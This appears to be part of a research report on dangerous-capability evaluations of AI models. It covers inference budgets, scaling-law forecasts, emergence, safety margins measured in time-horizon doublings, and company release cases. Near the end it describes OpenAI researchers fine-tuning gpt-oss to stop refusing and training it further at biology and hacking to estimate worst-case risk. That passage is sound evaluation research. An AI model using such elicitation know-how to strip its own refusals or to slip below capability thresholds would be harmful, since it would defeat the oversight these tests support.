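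In the last objection, to premise 2, a critic asked how anyone could find out whether a model can produce something catastrophic without letting it do so. The proponent answered that engineers routinely handle dangerous projects by writing down a design and testing it in a simulation. The critic thought this was reasonable for tall buildings, where builders can learn from small failures, and for nuclear bombs, which engineers can test somewhere remote. But biological weapons seemed to the critic inherently riskier to develop and test.

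Simulations work well for testing hacking ability. In AISI's tests, models attacked purpose-built networks, and a program recorded each completed step. Biological weapons have no equally convincing simulation, so testers have to rely on written plans and expert judgement.

How easily solutions can be checked also affects premise 1. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the largest reductions in training compute when solutions are easy to verify, because a model can make many attempts and keep the one that works. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by telling models in one condition whether each submission was correct, and in the other only that it had been saved. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations, AISI found that every model's performance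 levelled off within its usual budget.

The two premises therefore tend to hold or fail together. A developer can make a fairly good case for both when the threshold concerns hacking in a simulated network. When the threshold concerns advice on making a biological weapon, a failed attempt is harder to recognise with confidence, and extra inference is probably a worse substitute for a stronger model.

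### The budget that would cover the successor

The successor will reason too, and people will sometimes give it a much larger inference budget than usual. Neither argument covers that case. The order-of-appearance argument extends only to the successor without CoT. The inference-budget argument applies to the successor with CoT (the fourth cell of the table), but only when its budget is small.

To cover more of the cell, testers would have to start from the largest budget that anyone is likely to give the successor. If that budget is *B*, and the successor has *k* times the effective compute of the present model, the present model would need

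test budget = *B* × *k*^*a*.

The exponent *a* is the exchange rate between inference and training, and would be 1 if they were exchangeable one for one. Jones's result implies about 1.2, and Villalobos and Atkinson's range for reasoning tasks is 1 to 1.5. The table uses 1.2 and 1.5.

| Growth in effective compute (*k*) | Test budget if *a* = 1.2 | Test budget if *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's old trigger for a new assessment) | 5 × *B* | 8 × *B* |
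| 10 times | 16 × *B* | 32 × *B* |
| 35 times (a year of progress, by Anthropic's old estimate) | 71 × *B* | 207 × *B* |
| 100 times | 251 × *B* | 1,000 × *B* |

A hundred times the successor's budget could thus be about right for a model one year ahead. But that budget, *B*, has to be realistic. AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. If testers take 100,000 tokens as the usual budget and multiply by 100, they get 10 million, and every model will fail, however capable.

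With *B* at 50 million tokens, covering a year of progress would take 3.6 to 10 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. If costs rose in proportion, each attempt would cost roughly $700 to $2,100. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's suite of short hacking challenges would then cost between $250,000 and $740,000, which a leading developer could afford. The bigger difficulty is that testers would have to predict *B* as well as *k*, because 50 million tokens may soon be a small budget. AISI expects falling prices to put larger budgets within reach of more people.

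Giving a model more tokens also doesn't ensure that it uses them well. The formula assumes that the present model keeps improving over the whole range and that its successor improves at the same rate with more tokens. The evidence from cyber tasks contradicts the second assumption. If the successor makes better use of a large budget, the multiple needed grows with *B*, and once the present model stops improving, no multiple is large enough.

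No published study appears to have tested whether a model's results with this kind of budget bound what its successor can do. OpenAI tested a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of training compute, but it was studying how easily people can monitor reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues had three successive models from each of two companies attempt the same tasks with large budgets, which is close to the design needed to answer the question. However, they mainly report how much models gain from extra compute, not whether an older model's failures predict a newer one's.

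Developers could run the test on models that already exist. They would find the tasks an older model fails even with *k*^*a* times the budget, then count how many of those its successor solves, first with the usual budget and then with a large one. If the successor reliably solved even one, that would refute the upper bound. The share it solved would show how often predictions based on the older model are wrong.

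## Whether scores can predict a successor's abilities

Predicting a successor's abilities requires less of a test than setting an upper bound on them. A model's score without chain of thought (CoT) may be far below what it achieves with reasoning, but the lower score can still help to predict the higher one if the two have risen together in earlier models. This is the strongest argument for testing without scaffolds. Simple question sets are inexpensive, and developers can run them on every model under the same conditions, whereas agent scaffolds change from year to year. A developer can collect simple scores from dozens of models, learn how they relate to performance with CoT or agent scaffolds, and use that relationship to predict the performance of a model it hasn't built yet.

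### From simple scores to reasoning and agents

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed a method of this kind in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size or training compute. Researchers usually find one by training a series of models, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used models that others had already trained, which is why they called their laws observational.

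They began with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common tests, covering areas such as knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. Most of these tests resemble no-CoT evaluations because they ask for multiple-choice or other short answers, but one has the model write short programs. Because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores, or factors, that best capture the differences between models. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first alone accounted for nearly 80% and roughly measures general ability. The second gives most weight to maths and code, and the third to programming.

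The next step relates the factors to training compute. Within a family of models, each factor rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

factor = *θ* × log(training compute) + *ν*.

The values of *θ* and *ν* differ between families, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. But the factors mean the same thing for every family, so researchers can pool models that they couldn't compare by compute alone.

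Finally, the team fitted a logistic curve to the task they wanted to predict, using models that had already attempted it:

chance of success = σ(*b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + *b*₃*S*₃ + *a*),

where *S*₁ to *S*₃ are a model's three factors. To make the curves easier to read, they converted the factors into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to be equally capable. For a task that involves unscrambling words, their formula is σ(2.00 × log₁₀ *C* − 6.11), with *C* in units of 10²¹ operations. The smallest Llama 2 model used 84 units, which gives a success rate of 9%. Ten times as much compute gives 44%, and a hundred times gives 85%.

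Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting curves to weaker models and predicting the results of stronger ones.

| What they predicted | Models behind the curve | Models held out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which success had seemed to jump | Base models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, or a quarter of that for arithmetic | Base models above the cutoff | Accurate on most tasks, and much better than predictions from compute |
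| Two agent benchmarks | The weaker 90% of models | GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, GPT-4 on the other | Accurate |
| School maths, with and without CoT | 47 base models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 | 30 base models above the cutoff | Accurate |

The agent result is impressive because the held-out models scored more than 10 points above the rest, but it depends on very few models. When the team held out the top fifth of models on one of the benchmarks, the curve somewhat underestimated their scores. The agents also used simple scaffolds. Programming scores influenced the predictions most, which makes sense for tasks that involve issuing commands.

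The CoT result is closer to the problem of judging a successor. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to maths scores without CoT and another to scores with it, so the distance between the curves is the predicted CoT gain. They left the maths test out of the factors because including it would have made the task trivial. According to the earlier study of chain-of-thought prompting, nobody could have predicted CoT's success in large models from small ones, but Ruan and colleagues were able to do so with data from many more models. Some of their small models, such as Microsoft's Phi series, began to benefit from CoT much earlier than other families, which probably helped.

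This success doesn't support testing only without CoT. The researchers could plot the upper curve because they had run the weaker models *with* CoT. A developer that had never done so would have no CoT scores to relate to its simple scores.

The team also published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them against 20 models released by 1 September, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted results well on the tasks with apparent jumps. On school maths the forecasts were reasonable, though those for answers without CoT were somewhat off. This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted after the fact, but it covers only about three months of releases. Ruan and colleagues also limited their claims to basic prompting and simple scaffolds, leaving fine-tuning and heavier use of inference compute to later work.

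### Smooth progress and sudden success

A capability threshold usually concerns whole tasks, and success on whole tasks can rise much faster than the skills behind it. Wei, Tay and colleagues drew attention to such sudden improvements in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If that were true of dangerous abilities, a forecast from today's scores would be of little use.

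Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a model's probability of reasoning correctly may rise smoothly while a pass-or-fail score appears to jump. When the three researchers plotted the results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth.

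Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its loss per step is −ln *p*, and

chance of completing the task = *p*²⁰ = e^(−20 × loss).

Suppose also that each new model has half the loss per step of the one before.

| Model | Loss per step | Chance of getting a step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
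| Second | 0.2 | 82% | 2% |
| Third | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| Fifth | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

The loss falls at a steady rate, but on a test with 20 such tasks, the first two models would most likely complete none, the third about three and the fourth about seven. A developer that looked only at completed tasks would have seen no progress until the third model, but could have predicted that model's 14% success rate by measuring the loss per step.

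That prediction depends on knowing that the task has 20 steps, that they are about equally hard, and that the model can't repair its mistakes. Evaluators can arrange this in an artificial task, but they don't know in advance how many steps a real cyberattack will take. Even where the scoring explains a jump, the jump still matters for safety, because an attacker whose model gets 19 of the 20 steps right but fails on the last still hasn't broken in. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is about what a score means for mastery of the task, as well as the score's mathematical form.

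Later work has supported Schaeffer and colleagues on some jumps but not all. Ruan and colleagues found smooth, steep curves on several of the tasks that Wei and Tay's team listed as emergent. They point out that a steep curve is easy to mistake for a jump when only five models are spread over several orders of magnitude of compute.

By contrast, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through pretraining and scored them on two multiple-choice exams by accuracy and by two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three measures began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. A developer could have watched the loss fall steadily to that level without any of the three measures showing that improvement was near.

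Chance can also decide whether a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. The runs differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even under a continuous measure, the worst loss on any single token of the answer. The average over many such runs could rise gradually with scale even though each model either has the skill or lacks it. If large models behave the same way, the average of earlier models would describe no actual model, and the best possible forecast for a single successor would be the probability that it has the ability.

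*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported sharp transitions, but that researchers have also observed them in continuous metrics and inside models during training. According to the survey, which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms is still an open question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reaches largely the same conclusions.

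This is a reason to give partial credit on threshold tests. If evaluators record how many steps a model completes, forecasters have data to extrapolate from while the success rate is still zero. It is also a reason to be cautious about any forecast that starts from a success rate near zero, because the steepest part of the curve may lie just ahead. Ruan and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. To forecast results on harder benchmarks, they had to include stronger models in the fit because the weaker ones hadn't yet shown any real ability, and their confidence intervals could widen when few models scored above guessing.

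### One forecast for each level of elicitation

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published predictions for January 2026 in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, by fitting curves to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The method they chose first predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then uses a logistic curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. Elo ratings come from users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers.

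In the trial on past models, this method had a typical error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 12 for predicting scores directly from training compute and 20 for predicting Elo from compute and then scores from Elo. Release dates probably did better because they also reflect improvements in training methods. But some of the trial periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

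The team made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. For the low level, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and two million tokens. For the high level, they added the best published results from any scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

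| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Strong performance expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** (software) | 54% | 87% | 90% by January 2028 (low) or March 2026 (high) |
| **Cybench** (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 90% by June 2027 (low) or December 2026 (high) |
| **RE-Bench** (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0, the experts' level, by December 2026 |

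For software, the choice of elicitation level moved the forecast date for reaching 90% by almost two years. A developer that planned its safeguards around the low-elicitation forecast would have had that much less time than it thought. Even the models behind that forecast had far more help than a no-CoT evaluation allows. They had tools and many turns, and the prompt told them to think step by step and reason out loud before every command.

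The two Cybench forecasts are only 11 points apart. Pimpale and colleagues attribute this to how little effort anyone had put into eliciting hacking ability by then. A small gap between a basic result and the best published one may therefore mean that nobody has tried hard to elicit the ability. A missed gain would also matter more for a capability threshold in the hacking forecast than in the others.

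Claude Opus 4 soon passed the low forecast for software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives the model, which Anthropic released in May 2025, a score of 73.2%, 19 points above the low forecast for the following January. The scaffold was better than the forecasters' own, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 16 points. Subtracting those points from Opus 4's score still leaves 57%, slightly above the low forecast. The high forecast did better as a warning, because it had not yet proved too low. Opus 4 was 14 points below it with eight months to go.

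Pimpale and colleagues had anticipated this kind of error. They fitted almost all their curves to models whose improvement came mainly from pretraining. OpenAI's o1 had appeared five months before their paper, and they warned that training models to reason at length might speed up progress enough to invalidate even the high forecast. They also cautioned that they had few leading models to work with. For RE-Bench, their 95% interval for when models would match experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That range reflects their uncertainty, but it is too wide to give a developer much help in deciding when to have its safeguards ready.

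### The upper edge of attainable scores

An average is a poor guide to the worst case, because about half of all models will score above it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closer to a bound by estimating how high a model can score after post-training, given the compute used to pretrain its base model. Their data cover thousands of models from 2022 to 2026, most of them openly available and many of them different fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

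For each benchmark, they estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed. The curve has the form

attainable score = *y*₀ + *L* × σ(*a* + *b* × log₁₀ *C*),

where *C* is pretraining compute. Ordinary curve-fitting penalises errors above and below the curve equally, which pulls it towards the average. Zhang and colleagues instead penalised each point by which a model exceeded the curve 49 times as heavily as each point by which a model fell short. The fit therefore settles near the top of the data.

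They chose not to fit the maximum score. The highest score in a group tends to rise as the group grows, even if models aren't getting any better, and a single odd result can determine it. One fine-tuned version of a small Llama model scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the next best version scored 36%. The outlier may have trained on the test questions, which is a good reason for a developer planning its budget to ignore it. Someone looking for dangerous abilities would want to investigate it first, because an unusual score can also come from a new technique that works.

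To check whether the curves hold over time, the team divided models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next.

| Benchmark | Mainly tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU-Pro** | Knowledge | 56.3% | Stable |
| **GPQA** | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| **BBH** | Mixed reasoning | 70.0% | Stable |
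| **MUSR** | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| **IFEval** | Following instructions | 82.8% | Some drift |
| **MATH Lvl 5** | Hard competition maths | 53.9% | Marked drift |

"Stable" means that the share of later models at or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is good for a forecast but less reassuring for a safety decision, since the share of models above the curve could be 4%, twice the intended rate.

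The curves also held for most benchmarks when Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 further models, released up to March 2026. Hard maths was again the main exception. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable hard maths score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Treating the early maths curve as an upper bound for models of that size would have underestimated the later attainable score by about 90 points.

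The curves drifted on maths and instruction-following, the two benchmarks where post-training added the most, as one would expect if developers kept improving post-training. Base models scored far below the attainable level on both. On MMLU-Pro they were already close to it, so post-training added little. A no-CoT score should therefore predict a successor's knowledge better than its reasoning.

The MUSR results show more specifically the risk of testing models in a basic state. Larger base models had no clear advantage over smaller ones, but after post-training they could reach clearly higher scores than the smaller models. A developer that tested only base models might have concluded that size made no difference to multi-step reasoning. Across the benchmarks, base models' scores often fell as compute rose, while the scores they could reach after post-training rose much more consistently.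 A model's compute was therefore a more reliable guide to its potential than its own score before post-training.

The study's 98th percentile isn't a bound on a successor, for two reasons. First, a leading developer's next model will probably be among the best for its compute, not a random draw from thousands of models, many of them by small teams with modest resources. The chance that it exceeds the curve may therefore be well above 2%. Second, to avoid extrapolation, Zhang and colleagues deliberately tested each curve only on later models whose compute fell within the range of the earlier ones, but a leading developer's successor will often have more compute than any earlier model.

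The evidence on leading closed models is also thinner. Zhang and colleagues compared published scores with the models' known or estimated pretraining compute. Scores on graduate-level science questions rose clearly with compute, but scores on hard maths and mock contest problems showed no pattern. Pretraining compute no longer usefully predicted these models' performance in mathematics.

### When reasoning training broke the pattern

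All of these methods assume that the successor comes from the same population as the models used to fit the curve. It can be larger or newer, but its training must be similar enough that a given set of simple scores or amount of compute still implies the same performance on the target task. Ruan and colleagues tested whether curves extend to larger models trained and prompted in familiar ways, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether curves hold as methods change, but at familiar amounts of compute. A leading developer's successor may differ from its predecessors in both compute and methods.

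Reasoning training broke the assumption for the most advanced models in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. Ruan and colleagues had stopped collecting models for their check on 1 September, so their formulas passed a real test, but one that didn't cover the change most likely to make them fail. The drift in maths among open models had started somewhat earlier, in the third quarter of 2024, so reasoning training can't explain all of it.

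The break is worse for a forecast based on no-CoT scores than for the others. The no-CoT maths scores of OpenAI's models barely moved after o1, so a curve fitted to older models would have predicted almost no change in ability. Adding similar questions wouldn't have helped, because the improvement was in something they didn't measure. A forecaster using release dates could at least have assumed that some kind of progress would continue.

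Researchers can correct a curve once they have enough models of the new kind. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same results as 47, so this need not take long or cost much. However, researchers must test those models both with and without reasoning, and the models must already exist. Zhang and colleagues note that a new training method would show up in their data when too many of the next period's models exceeded the curve. By then, developers would already have released the models the forecast was meant to warn about.

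## What safety margin would turn a test result into an upper bound

A developer that can't precisely forecast a successor model's capabilities can still leave room for error by acting while test results are well below the threshold. The margin it needs depends on everything that could raise performance before the next test.

### The condition

Time horizons suit this calculation because improvements tend to multiply them. Going from five minutes to ten counts as one doubling, and so does going from five hours to ten. If a developer expresses every quantity in doublings (the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon), it can add the gains up, and its models stay below the threshold as long as

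*M* + *S* + *E* + *G* < *T*.

| Term | Meaning | How a developer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| ***M***, measured ability | The model's horizon in the test, as testers ran it | The test itself |
| ***S***, known scaffolds | What the same model gains from reasoning, tools and budgets that exist today | A second test of the same model |
| ***E***, new elicitation | What the same model would gain from methods that someone finds before the next test | A forecast |
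| ***G***, growth | How far the successor exceeds the present model when both have all this help | A forecast, until the successor exists |
| ***T***, threshold | The horizon at which stronger safeguards become necessary | A decision, usually made in words and then translated into hours |

The growth term has to compare the two models with reasoning switched on, because the successor may make better use of chain of thought (CoT) than the present model does, and a trend in no-CoT scores would not include that growth.

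The known-scaffold term can be close to zero if testers already use a competent scaffold, as METR (2026) did with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But in a no-CoT evaluation, it includes everything that reasoning and tools add.

Developers have rarely quantified the effect of future improvements in elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic's teams informally estimated that three more months of better elicitation, with no further pretraining, would give Claude 3 a roughly 30% chance of passing the company's early-warning tests for autonomy. They gave the same odds for passing at least one of the warning tests on weapons, and 5% for hacking. A 30% chance of passing is too high for the original test result to serve as an upper bound, though such estimates can help a company decide where to direct its research.

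### A worked example

If the threshold is eight hours, the top of the range in Anthropic's old checkpoint for software tasks, GPT-5.5's no-CoT horizon of about 3 minutes leaves a margin of 7.3 doublings (log₂(480 / 3) ≈ 7.3). But Claude Opus 4.6, a model of the same generation, has a horizon of about 12 hours with reasoning and tools. That is 7.9 doublings above 3 minutes, so known scaffolds alone would use up the whole margin.

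This comparison is only illustrative because it combines two models and two sets of tasks. METR has no time horizon for GPT-5.5, but rough pairs exist for two other models.

| | Horizon without CoT | Doublings to 8 hours | Horizon with reasoning and tools | Doublings from reasoning and tools | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5 without, Opus 4.6 with** | 3 minutes | 7.3 | 12 hours | 7.9 | −0.6 |
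| **Claude Opus 4.5** | About 3.5 minutes | 7.1 | 320 minutes | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 15 to 40 minutes | 3.6 to 5.0 | About 40 hours | 5.9 to 7.3 | −2.3 |

The no-CoT figure for Opus 4.5 comes from Greenblatt's maths problems, using times that the model itself estimated. The model's other horizon comes from METR's January table and may be up to 20% too high. The last row is the least certain because Astra's 40 hours is based on a press report that said "working week".

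Only Opus 4.5 has any margin left for new elicitation and growth, and that margin is very small, at 0.6 doublings. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, so growth alone would use up the margin in about seven weeks. METR added Opus 4.5 to its tracker on 19 December 2025 and Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour time horizon, nine weeks later, on 20 February 2026.

The last column doesn't depend on the no-CoT result. *M* and *S* add up to the horizon with reasoning and tools, so a developer that has measured this horizon can leave the no-CoT score out of the calculation. Without that measurement, the developer must guess a term that makes up more than nine-tenths of the distance to the threshold in every row.

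### How uncertain the terms are

Astra's no-CoT horizon comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which reran most of the benchmarks that Ward and colleagues had used for earlier models. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, leaving too few failures to fit a reliable curve. The short-answer tests alone gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

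One reader asked what evidence supported that assumption. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles and acknowledged that their approach wasn't very principled. They put the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, a range of almost three doublings.

Even the low end of that range is surprising. Ward and colleagues projected about 7 minutes for 2028, and Astra appears to have passed that in 2026. At their doubling time of 373 days, going from 3 minutes to 15 should have taken more than two years. A developer that used the no-CoT trend as its growth term would therefore have underestimated even the next no-CoT score. The new figure also casts some doubt on whether performance without CoT is still falling further behind, because reasoning and tools add about as many doublings for Astra as for Opus 4.5, based on the rough numbers in the table.

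Measurements with reasoning and tools can be just as uncertain. Depending on how it counted cheating, METR (2026) gave estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that span more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of growth at the recent rate.

### How large the margin would have to be

Suppose a developer tests its model with reasoning and tools, and wants the result to hold for six months, the interval in Anthropic's old policy. Six months of growth at METR's recent rate comes to about two doublings. Allow one more for new elicitation. This is a guess, but not a pessimistic one, since one model in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests gained about 2.6 doublings from a 20-fold larger token budget. The developer would then have to act once its model's horizon reached

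8 hours / 2³ = 1 hour.

In 2025, a margin of three doublings would have been enough on METR's tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR listed that April, has a horizon of 60 minutes in the January table. GPT-5, listed four months later, has a horizon of 214 minutes, which is 1.8 doublings longer.

However, a margin based on average expectations will prove too small about half the time if forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high. To do better, the developer has to allow for errors in the terms. Suppose the typical error (standard deviation) is half a doubling for the measurement, and one doubling each for new elicitation and growth. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the sum is

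√(0.5² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5 doublings.

For 95% confidence, the developer needs an extra margin of 1.645 × 1.5, or about 2.5, doublings. The total margin is 5.5 doublings, so the developer would have to act when a model's horizon reaches about 11 minutes. Among OpenAI's models in METR's January figures, GPT-4o was below that level and GPT-5 was far above it.

A developer with only no-CoT results would need a much larger margin. If reasoning and tools add 6.5 doublings, as they did for Opus 4.5, the one-hour limit becomes a no-CoT horizon of 40 seconds, and the 11-minute limit becomes 7 seconds. Every advanced model would fail such a requirement, so the developer could not use it to identify which of them are dangerous.

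The result would still be a prediction, because the 95% depends on the developer's guesses about the errors. The assumption that these errors are independent is also weak, because a new way of training models to reason could raise both the present model's potential and the successor's growth by more than either had risen before.

### What a developer would have to defend

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind any claim that tests show a model is safe. Three concern existing models and seven future ones, with some overlap. Most correspond to terms in the condition.

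| Assumption | Term | Can a developer justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm | *T* | Perhaps for misuse by people, but it is much harder for models acting on their own |
| A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one | *M* | Perhaps for misuse, if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do |
| Evaluators have elicited the model's abilities adequately | *S*, *E* | Perhaps for misuse, if evaluators have advantages that attackers lack |
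| Certain warning abilities must appear before the dangerous ones | *G* | Not rigorously at present |
| The gap between the warning and the danger is wide enough to catch | *G* | Not at present, since nobody can predict its size |
| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | *G* | Possibly, if developers have to report honestly |
| Forecasts are accurate enough to act on | *E*, *G* | Not yet, because forecasters have no track record |

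An evaluation without chain of thought violates the elicitation assumption by design. It may also violate the assumption about test tasks, because a model that can't find a bug immediately may still find it by working through the program.

A safety margin relies on the two assumptions about warnings. In their later paper, on what evaluations can and cannot do, Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a margin can fail. The gap between the warning ability and the dangerous one may be narrower than developers expected, so that a model acquires the dangerous ability between two scheduled tests. Or a single cause may produce both abilities together, leaving no gap. Reasoning training is plausibly such a cause. It could take a model from failing easy hacking tasks to completing difficult ones within one generation, so an evaluator who was waiting for success on the easy tasks would get no warning.

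A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may look safe, but it could learn what it lacks from instructions and examples in its prompt. The paper concludes that evaluators can't establish upper bounds under the current approach of judging models by observed behaviour, but it also claims that tests can indicate the latest point at which a developer must act.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish their assumptions and defend them before independent experts. If the experts found the defence inadequate, development would have to stop, even if the model had failed every test for dangerous capabilities. They think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so a regulator who applied this rule strictly would stop most work on advanced models. A milder version could require the list and the review without the automatic halt. A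 developer relying on no-CoT results would still have to explain why attackers wouldn't let the model reason.

### Training a model on the dangerous task

Developers can reasonably argue that they only need to know what a realistic attacker could get out of a model, even if no test can put an upper bound on everything it could ever do. If the developer has better tools and more computing power than the attacker, and its own researchers train the model for the dangerous task and still fail, the attacker will probably fail too.

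OpenAI tried this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its openly available model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to improve it at biology and hacking. The model had a web browser or a command line and used its highest reasoning setting throughout.

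Training made a large difference in biology. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the human experts' baseline. The released model already had the ability, despite its score. In hacking, the gains were within the margin of error. The original model hadn't refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Other elicitation methods, including additional training on successful examples and choosing among several actions, added no more than four percentage points.

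The team then compared the result with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. The trained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests and about as well on outside biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, and OpenAI released it.

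This is much better evidence than an ordinary failed test. It covers the known-scaffold term almost completely for this attacker, and some of the new-elicitation term, because OpenAI used training methods that most outsiders didn't have. Comparing the model with o3 also avoided the need to translate the High threshold into a score, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the earlier judgement about o3.

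Wallace and colleagues give several reasons they may not have drawn out the model's full capabilities. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, and their scaffolds were simple. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and an attacker might gain some capability by adding it back. The researchers also estimated that the model would need several hundred tries per problem to reach a 75% success rate on their hardest hacking puzzles. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public source code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who had to stay hidden on a live network.

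Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning can give evaluators an advantage, but only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Fine-tuning also needs examples of success, which nobody has for attacks that humans haven't discovered. The method therefore works best for estimating how much harm of known kinds a known kind of attacker could do with today's techniques.

The worst-case training put a ceiling on gpt-oss's capabilities, but it doesn't measure how much more capable the next open model could be. OpenAI's researchers warned that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued. A developer would have to repeat the exercise for each release, which is feasible but yields a result only after the successor exists.

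### Cases in which the margin ran out

OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024 with a system card reporting its safety tests. Critics said OpenAI had run tests on an earlier version than the one customers received. They also objected that OpenAI's elicitation could establish only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, while a release decision needs an upper bound. In a later framework, OpenAI accepted that any one-time elicitation gives a lower bound.

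If the critics were right, the test result came from a different model than the one released. Versions of a model can differ considerably, as the preview and full versions of o1 did on the AIME maths contest. The AIME gap doesn't show how far off the disputed safety results were, but a developer that tests one version and releases another has to add the difference between them to its margin. The critics worried less about o1 than about a later model that might reach the High threshold after modest changes without anyone noticing.

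In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Its policy required testers to use versions without harmlessness training, so refusals should not have hidden much of the model's ability, but the results were hard to interpret. Anthropic later described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly. Because the models pass, Anthropic can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing these tests isn't enough to show that the risk is high.

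Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. At the recent growth rate METR reports, a nine-month trial would describe a model three doublings behind the newest one. The rule in version 2.2 of the policy nevertheless worked as intended. Anthropic couldn't show that it still had a margin, so it treated the model as if there were none. It developed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost.

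The margin for GPT-6 Astra ran out faster. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models High in cybersecurity, as SiliconANGLE reported, so the only level left was Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

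The tests included ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran them on Astra without its production safeguards. The company released the model two days after confirming the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking.

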